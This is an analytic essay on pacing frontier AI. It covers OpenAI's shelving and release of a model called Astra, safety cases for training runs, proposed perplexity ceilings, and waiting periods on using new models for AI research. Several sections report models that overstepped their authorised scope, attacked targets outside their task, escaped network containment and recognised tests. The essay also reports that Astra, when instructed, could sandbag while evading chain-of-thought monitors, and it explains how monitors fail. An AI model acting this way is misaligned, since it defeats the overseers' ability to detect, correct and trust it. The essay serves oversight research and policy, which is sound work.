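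GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of evidence stopping a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, so a ceiling based only on capability might have allowed its release.

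The two pauses with a stated length total 25 days. If training compute grows fivefold a year, stopping all growth for 25 days would leave frontier training compute only about a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's pauses didn't stop all growth, so their effect on the pace of AI was probably smaller still. The pauses do show that a leading company will sometimes interrupt expensive work for safety.

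### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for RL training, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. They also advise keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the graders.

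OpenAI wanted developers to justify frontier RL runs with safety cases, but called such cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines didn't cover deployment.

That almost reverses the usual arrangement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. An aircraft maker can make that argument about an aircraft it has already built. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will change during the run and may gain abilities nobody has tested. The case must therefore rely heavily on containment, and nine days earlier a model had got past OpenAI's containment.

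By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. A model starts in isolated research systems without live internet access, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to the public. The review before employees use a model fills a gap in Rolling Thresholds, which requires approval to sell a model but not to use it inside the company. However, OpenAI's reviewers and developers work for the same company.

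### How good was the evidence about Astra?

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on tests showing that it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, researchers took 54,218 coding tasks from employees' past work and had both models continue them. According to OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked systems outside its task, while Sol without its usual safeguards did so in more than half of attempts.

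But a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that, given the limited time and Astra's high awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

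OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning in the coding tasks showed awareness of being tested only 9.6 percent of the time. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than the other model. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. It doesn't rule out awareness that Astra never wrote down, a possibility that matters more for Astra than for earlier models.

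Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI found that they could learn less from Astra's than from Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The limit rose from problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes to ones that would take 30.9 minutes, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Sol.

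AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It didn't test whether Astra would do so, and made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall. In several of OpenAI's tests, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught nearly all the misbehaviour that they missed when they saw only its reasoning. But OpenAI expects that if future models decline in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

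The most serious problem for a ceiling is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A model passes a ceiling based on dangerous abilities by scoring low, so a model that could fail on purpose without getting caught could pass when it shouldn't. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, monitors of its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases on a test of dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging. The tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and are not evidence that it was sandbagging on its own.

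High scores are therefore much better evidence than low ones. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity is hard to dispute, because the model found new flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks. OpenAI's finding that Astra fell short of High in AI self-improvement depends on the model having performed as well as it could. In biology, OpenAI addressed a milder version of this problem by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score on one test from 63 to 90 percent and put it above the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, but it works only when the model openly refuses.

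The outside testers didn't always agree with OpenAI about what Astra would do or how dangerous it was. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it still attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra had made no such attacks in OpenAI's own test, so a reviewer who had seen only that test would have been too reassured. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how far this explained the attacks. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

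Irregular, a security company, found Astra less dangerous than the label "Critical" might suggest. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI relied on its own experts' more alarming results rather than using Irregular's to argue that Astra was only "High".

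*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI claimed more about Astra's alignment than its evidence justified, and that some of the better behaviour might be a warning sign. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this general point. Six days after the release, it added a statement to the system card that finding no failures in the tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The qualification is right, but it would have helped reviewers more before the release.

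### What a law could change

Several weaknesses in this record exist because the ceilings are voluntary. Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compared all allow for updates as companies learn more about the risks. Allowing updates is reasonable because the first versions were bound to contain mistakes, but it also lets a company relax a rule just before the rule would stop it.

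A law could require outside approval for changes and make every competitor wait under the same conditions. Such a law would greatly weaken Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, at least within the countries that had it. Some legal requirements already exist. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says in it that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

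No law would remove the difficulties with the evidence, because a government reviewer would be assessing the same model, which might recognise the tests and reveal little in its reasoning. More time and access would help, since Apollo had only three days and AISI couldn't complete its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Embedded evaluators could have both, although companies might then put pressure on them.

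OpenAI's experience also suggests that evidence can justify stopping more easily than continuing. A break-in, an escape from network controls and a failed internal test each gave the company a clear reason to stop. To continue, it had to rely partly on tests that found few or no failures, and Apollo didn't think such results proved much. A legal ceiling could therefore let one serious failure block a rise, but require more than a set of tests without failures to permit one.

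It is still unclear what the additional evidence should be. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The system card gives no figure for that limit, though OpenAI has since proposed common limits for the industry.

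## OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, raised when monitoring improves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in an essay for the company that AI developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a company post and proposed broader limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as their own abilities grow.

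These are evidence-contingent ceilings with no timetable, and the burden of proof is on the developers. Almost everything else is still open.

| | Pachocki's essay | Altman and Brockman's post |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Perplexity and other measurements | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| First limit | No number | No number |
| Condition for going further | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Sufficient safeguards, with a focus on monitoring at the first threshold |
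| Start date | None | None |
| Judge | None | None, though they expect the standards to require some judgement |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Role of government | None | None, though "society" must decide how far AI should exceed people |

Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities once OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but that is a forecast, not a proposed limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

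OpenAI was clearer about institutions three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, suggested limiting how fast frontier capability grows each year. It also called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and require audits. The new proposal replaces the rate limit with a ceiling and has no inspectors.

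### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text that the model didn't see in training and look up the probability p_i that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

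OpenAI publishes the average before taking the exponential, which is called log-perplexity or, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains, cross-entropy loss. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

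Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a ceiling on capability sets a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a model that scored 0.71 would be allowed and one that scored 0.69 would not. To raise the ceiling, the companies would lower the minimum, perhaps to 0.66.

### Why perplexity is attractive

Developers can measure perplexity at any point in training by running the unfinished model on the test text. The score usually falls smoothly as they add compute and data, so they can use small runs to forecast roughly where a large one will end. A company that had agreed to a limit of 0.70 could plan a run to finish at 0.72 and stop it early if the score fell faster than expected. It would need some margin, because the score often drops quickly near the end of a run, when developers make the updates to the model smaller. The company would have much less warning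 before it reached a limit on benchmark scores.

Perplexity also avoids the worst problem of the compute timetables, because the score reflects better algorithms. If a company discovers a method that reaches the 0.70 limit with a third of the compute, the limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar point from an employee of the evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

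Pachocki considers it important that the measure works no matter how much of the research AI does. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in quick succession in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text), much as it suddenly began solving mathematical problems. He doubts that monitoring would keep up. OpenAI's scores fell steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

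Abilities may emerge abruptly even when the score improves smoothly. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Choosing 0.70 as the first limit would therefore be a guess. As thezvi points out, it also isn't clear that better prediction caused the leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

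The size of each step is also uncertain. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the ceiling rises from 0.76 to 0.70. The models' avoidable error falls by 13 percent if the unpredictable part is 0.30 (from 0.46 to 0.40), but by 38 percent if it is 0.60 (from 0.16 to 0.10). Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. The steps should therefore shrink as the ceiling rises, but no one can calculate by how much.

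### Two scores for equally good predictions

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-byte text the same probability, so that each needs 700 bits to encode it. One splits the text into 250 tokens, an average of 2.8 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2^2.8, or about 7.0. The other splits it into 200 tokens, an average of 3.5 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2^3.5, or about 11.3. The second model looks much worse, although both predict the text equally well.

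A company could get around the limit by switching to longer tokens. For example, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.60 per token would violate a minimum of 0.70. If longer tokens reduced the token count by 20 percent, an equally good model would score 0.60 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and appear to comply.

Tokenization may also have distorted OpenAI's own graph. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o, that has about twice the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, so without a correction the later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are.

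The usual repair is to divide the total cost by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total bits ÷ total bytes

Both models in the example then score 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7, however they split the text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks companies might need to report this figure in future. For now he has published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text, which Suleyman calls a special case.

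A limit set in bits per byte must also specify which text to use. OpenAI's published scores come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, but he acknowledges that they are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. A company could get around a limit based on code by leaving most code out of pretraining, recording a score within the limit and teaching the model to program afterwards. A broader mixture of texts would make that harder, but someone would have to decide how much each kind counts. Measuring per byte also favours some languages over others, because a Chinese character normally takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

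If the test text gets into the training data, the model may memorise it and score better than it should. This problem, called contamination, helps companies cheat on a leaderboard, but under a ceiling it would make their model look more capable than it is and reach the limit early. Companies would have a good reason to keep the test text out of their training data, and to lobby for a test text as unlike that data as possible.

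A neutral body could choose the texts, keep them secret and replace them regularly. It could run the same older models on the old and new texts to keep the scale consistent. It would still need to either send the secret texts to the companies or get access to their models. Embedded evaluators could avoid that problem by doing the measuring inside each company.

### What later training adds

Perplexity describes the base model, before the company trains it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing perplexity. In OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 has nearly the same score as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. thezvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and later training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly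 beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could probably still have built something close to GPT-5.2.

That reading assumes the graph is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test data.

Pachocki would answer that later training mainly draws out abilities already latent in the base model, so limiting the base model limits what companies can eventually draw out. This may be true, but the years after GPT-4 suggest that companies can keep drawing out more from the same base model for a long time. If so, a perplexity limit alone would slow frontier progress much less than one might expect.

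O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a perplexity score can't show what an agent will do when given an API key (a credential that lets it use other software). He likes the idea of making further training depend on demonstrated control, but would test whether models complete tasks, respect access limits and behave safely in isolated environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who warn that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

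These objections would be decisive if OpenAI wanted to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki himself lists the distance between perplexity and practical tasks as a weakness, and he wants other measurements too. The effect of the limits depends heavily on how companies combine them. If a model breaks the rule only when it exceeds every limit, a company can keep improving any capability that the slowest-rising measure misses. If exceeding any one limit breaks the rule, a test of agents could catch a model that reasoning has made dangerous, and the perplexity limit would still stop a model that has a very strong base but performs badly on the test, perhaps on purpose.

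Altman and Brockman's broader limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, needs a measure other than perplexity, and they don't propose one. They call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people, and perplexity includes no such comparison. Even fairly old language models predict the next token better than people do.

Safety evidence alone also couldn't justify raising that limit, because Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they couldn't understand it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that monitoring and alignment will limit progress at first, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

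### What a monitoring milestone would have to show

Pachocki gives the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone. The current monitors already get less information from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessor's. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that Pachocki co-wrote a technical paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but potentially fragile. He worries that models may learn to reason in ways that don't appear in language people can monitor. A successor would probably have to examine a model's internal calculations or rely more on its actions.

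"A successor" is too vague a milestone, because a company could develop one that works badly. The milestone should specify both how much misbehaviour the monitor must catch and how often it may raise a false alarm, because a monitor with a high catch rate can still raise too many false alarms to investigate. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95 percent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless tasks will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. If the company can investigate only 100 alarms a day, chosen at random, it will find about one real case.

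To measure the catch rate, researchers need misbehaviour they know about. They can instruct or train a model to sabotage some tasks and hide it, then see whether the monitor notices. A demanding test would include cases where the model writes no reasoning and cases where it knows how the monitor works. Outsiders should design some of the cases, because the company that passes will be allowed to train a more capable model. Even then, a monitor that catches sabotage that researchers induced may miss sabotage that a model comes up with by itself.

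It is harder to tell whether the monitor will still work on models just above the new limit. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the companies want to move it to 0.66. As with any limit that moves in steps, reviewers would have to extrapolate from models within the current limit, which is risky by Pachocki's own argument. He expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, along with weaker methods for auditing alignment and models that more often realise when someone is testing or training them. A monitor that catches 99 percent of planted misbehaviour at 0.70 might do much worse at 0.68.

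Reviewers can get some evidence of whether the monitor will work on more capable models by testing it on a series of existing ones. If it catches 99 percent at 0.80, 98 percent at 0.75 and 97 percent at 0.70, a small step further looks reasonable. If it catches 99, 97 and 90 percent, it is getting worse quickly, and reviewers should probably refuse even if the agreement requires only 90. They could also test a deliberately weaker monitor. If a monitor built from a model at 0.76 can supervise one at 0.70, the method has already worked across a gap of 0.06, which is larger than the planned step of 0.04. Neither test rules out a sudden failure, but both provide more evidence than a single pass at the current limit.

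Since developers can measure perplexity during a run, they could also raise the ceiling in very small steps. A company might train from 0.70 to 0.69, stop, and continue only if the monitor still works. This would be expensive. Monitors watch finished agents, so at each stop the company would have to put a copy of the unfinished model through its later training before testing the monitor on it. The company would also have to contain that model during the test, because it would be more capable than any the monitor had supervised before. Stopping this often still seems safer than allowing the whole move to 0.66 after one milestone. OpenAI has not proposed stops like these as part of the common limits.

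### Which companies would accept a limit

Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and hoped companies could discuss perplexity as part of their commitment to common standards under the White House accord of September. In the responses thezvi collected, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Much of the praise was for publishing the figures, which is easier to support than a limit. Microsoft has also committed to sharing its progress in pretraining, but hasn't promised to stop at any particular score.

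Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. Nathan Calvin, another commenter, suspects that the company has equivalent figures and wants it to release them. Securities law may prevent this for now, because Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Investors could ask why a figure published now wasn't in its prospectus.

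Hindustan Times also questions whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a cap. Even if they did, someone else could download a model that scored 0.71 and keep training it past a limit of 0.70. The agreement would have to cover everyone with enough computing power to do that, including companies that have never trained a frontier model from scratch.

Companies that agree not to build better products may also violate antitrust law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that companies couldn't coordinate without an exemption from the US government. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that developers needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to start earning trust, and that OpenAI would need the government's help mainly with international coordination. He is right about steps a company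 can take alone, such as publishing its scores or writing a safety case before a large training run. A joint promise to stop at 0.70 is legally riskier, and neither of OpenAI's November posts addresses that risk.

A law could solve this problem and also provide the judge and penalty that the proposal lacks. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* says that Altman and Brockman propose neither a law nor mandatory government controls, whereas Amodei wants binding rules. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections could bring new efforts to regulate AI, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

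Without inspection, each company would have to trust its rivals' reports. Data centre owners can help expose a breach of a compute limit, but a company that breaks a perplexity limit might use no more chips than an honest rival with worse algorithms. Only its own employees would see the score. Diario TI reports that in another essay Pachocki called for external audits and for public bodies to be involved, and a perplexity limit would probably need both.

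## Age limits and waiting periods for the models that build new models

AI companies now use their newest models for much of the research that goes into the next ones. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both proposed restricting this practice, called AI R&D automation, by the age of the model. Such a limit stays a fixed time behind the frontier, so nobody has to choose a number, as OpenAI's perplexity limits would require, or approve each increase.

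### A limit that trails the frontier by nine months

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that American companies should do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model that has finished training by time t. The best model that researchers may use is then

R(t) = F(t − 9 months)

Companies could still train and sell models of any capability. In October 2027, their researchers could use models that finished training by January 2027. A model that finished in June 2027 would become available to them in March 2028, without an application or a review.

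An inspector needs only one date for each model and doesn't have to measure what it can do. But the date may be hard to determine, because companies keep training their models after release. If every update restarts the waiting period, a company that fixes a security flaw loses a research tool for nine months. If updates don't count, the company can keep improving an old model and use the improved version immediately. The rule also shares a weakness with rate limits. If a company secretly uses a new model to build a far better one, the better one becomes a legal research tool nine months later.

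The alternative is to bar models above a fixed score, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from AI research. Suppose the frontier is at 160 points today and gains 15 a year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace. A fixed limit of 160 would change nothing today, whereas the age limit would immediately restrict researchers to models at about 149 or below. After nine months the age limit would also allow models up to 160, and from then on it would be the looser limit. After three years, the frontier would be at 205, the age limit would allow models up to 194, and the fixed limit would still be 160.

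A fixed limit is better if people know which capability level is dangerous. If models above a capability level of 160 could sabotage research without getting caught, a fixed limit at 160 would bar them from that research permanently, while an age limit would only delay their use by nine months. The AI Futures Project still considers the delay an advantage because it postpones when AIs could align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

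The age limit would also reverse the usual order of access to a new model. Companies can currently use a model internally for months before they sell it, which Rolling Thresholds would still allow. With a nine-month limit, customers would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build a successor, giving outsiders months to find its flaws first.

### Amodei's five principles

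In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he saw the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

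Dario Amodei's second essay, dated 30 November, outlines a possible federal law. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the essay's passage on self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have allowed for years, to AI building its own successor without people intervening or understanding what it does. He thinks AI may soon be able to build a successor this way and that no company should permit it.

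He suggests drawing a line between these extremes with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The word "significantly" matters because a company might split one large advance into several small ones and claim that none of them requires a wait. An age limit on every model would avoid this problem.

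The waiting period is one of five principles. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes the first three in the table, and Common Dreams (2026) summarises the thresholds in the last.

| Principle | What the law would require | Timed or dependent on evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each training run, internal use and commercial release; public reports of serious incidents | Produces evidence |
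| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations; a regulator may block a dangerous model | Depends on evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with employee-like access who check whether the company follows its safety rules | Produces evidence |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much better model helps build its successors | Timed, but an agency may extend it |
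| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further | Depends on evidence |

Under the waiting period and the safety thresholds together, a company could advance only after the wait had ended and it had met the thresholds. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes similar safeguards, which OpenAI wants companies to have before they cross each successive level of intelligence. Both proposals raise the question of who decides whether a company has met the requirements.

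### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

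A company that already tests its models for two weeks before giving them to researchers would lose little or nothing under the rule. This makes the rule easy to adopt, but also suggests that it would achieve little.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to improve the model's security and alignment before training begins, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Amodei says no safety incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which limits AI research more directly than delaying a release does.

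According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters so that their weights are harder to steal. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues, however, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time.

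Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The delay wasn't entirely new either, since the company had told investors in a filing for its stock market listing in October that it had put off pretraining for "more than a month" to protect its weights. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is reasonable evidence that the delay happened, but not that the company used the time well.

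### How far behind is a model that is nine months old?

A lag measured in days can be converted into capability by multiplying it by the speed of progress:

gap = speed × lag

At 15 points a year, nine months of progress is 15 × 0.75, or about 11 points. The table also shows what happens if progress becomes two or four times as fast.

| Lag | Gap at 15 ECI points a year | Gap at 30 | Gap at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
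| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 9 months | 11.3 | 22.5 | 45 |

The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up, even if nobody changes it. The AI Futures Project likes this because it considers fast progress more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself also have less reason to object to the rule, since they expect it to be a small burden.

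There is already some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors now expect that in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would probably rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI researchers.

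A lag also weakens the feedback that makes progress accelerate. Suppose capability now grows by 15 points a year, and research speed doubles whenever the models doing it gain 15 points. Without a lag, each gain speeds up the next, and the formula gives infinite capability after about 17 months. A real company would run short of chips first, but its progress would still be a runaway. With a nine-month lag, capability would be only about 23 points higher after 18 months, which is close to today's pace. Research would by then be about one and a half times as fast as at the start, so the lag postpones the acceleration considerably but doesn't prevent it.

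The AI Futures Project uses its own, more detailed model to compare the age limit with a rule that would reserve 70 percent of companies' compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Under the age limit, progress would be faster at low capability and slower at high capability, which is better if most of the danger comes late. The project still thinks a well-run limit on risk would do better than either rule.

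The much shorter waits that Amodei suggests would gain much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's latest model of when superintelligence (ASI) will arrive. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Research slowed only a little because companies kept using their best older model, which was only slightly behind. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much.

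Häggström uses a cruder calculation and gets a longer delay from the 14-day rule. He assumes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the model's estimate of 37 days suggests he is right.

The effect of a waiting period or age limit also depends on how often companies release models. If a company finishes a new model every four months, a 60-day wait means its researchers use the previous model for about half of that time and the newest one for the rest. A nine-month limit always keeps them two or three models behind. Any lag shorter than the interval between models lets researchers use the newest model for part of that interval, though the intervals may shrink if AI speeds up research.

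None of these lags requires anyone to show that a model is safe. Under a plain 60-day rule, a company may use the model on day 61 even if testers have learned nothing about it, and a model that hid its aims during the wait will probably keep hiding them. The time helps only if people use it to test the model and can act on what they find. Amodei's agency could extend the wait if it has enough evidence before the deadline. The AI Futures Project's age limit doesn't include an extension, though nine months of public use should reveal more than 60 days of testing.

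### What counts as AI research?

Checking a model's age is simple, but enforcing the rule also requires knowing what the model is doing. The AI Futures Project would have auditors examine a model's activity to decide whether the model is conducting or assisting with AI research. It thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

If a new model makes chips' mathematical operations more efficient, every later training run becomes cheaper. Amodei includes such work among the mundane uses that companies have allowed for years, but a ban on any assistance with AI research would cover it. A ban that broad might also stop an engineer from asking the new model to explain an error message. A narrower ban could exempt routine engineering that adds up to much of the speed-up. The broad ban seems safer for a short wait, because it is easier to check and companies can tolerate the inconvenience for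 60 days, though nine months would be much harder.

Safety work is harder to classify, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for building the next one. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its 14-day rule and decides for itself which work qualifies. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

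The project also describes a way to avoid judging the purpose of each experiment. Companies would set aside some compute for safety research, publish the code and results, and not use AI for safety research with any other compute. A company that used the set-aside compute for capability research would be paying for results that also benefit its competitors. But companies won't want to run safety experiments on their best production code if competitors can read it. The project therefore suggests starting with about 5 percent of compute, letting auditors approve exceptions, and raising the share to perhaps 25 percent once the arrangement works.

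Exempting safety research also weakens one of the main reasons for the age limit. A model trying to shape its successor could do so most easily while working on the successor's alignment, and the exemption would let the newest models do that work. A better rule would probably let new models test and monitor other systems while older models, or people, decide how to train the next model.

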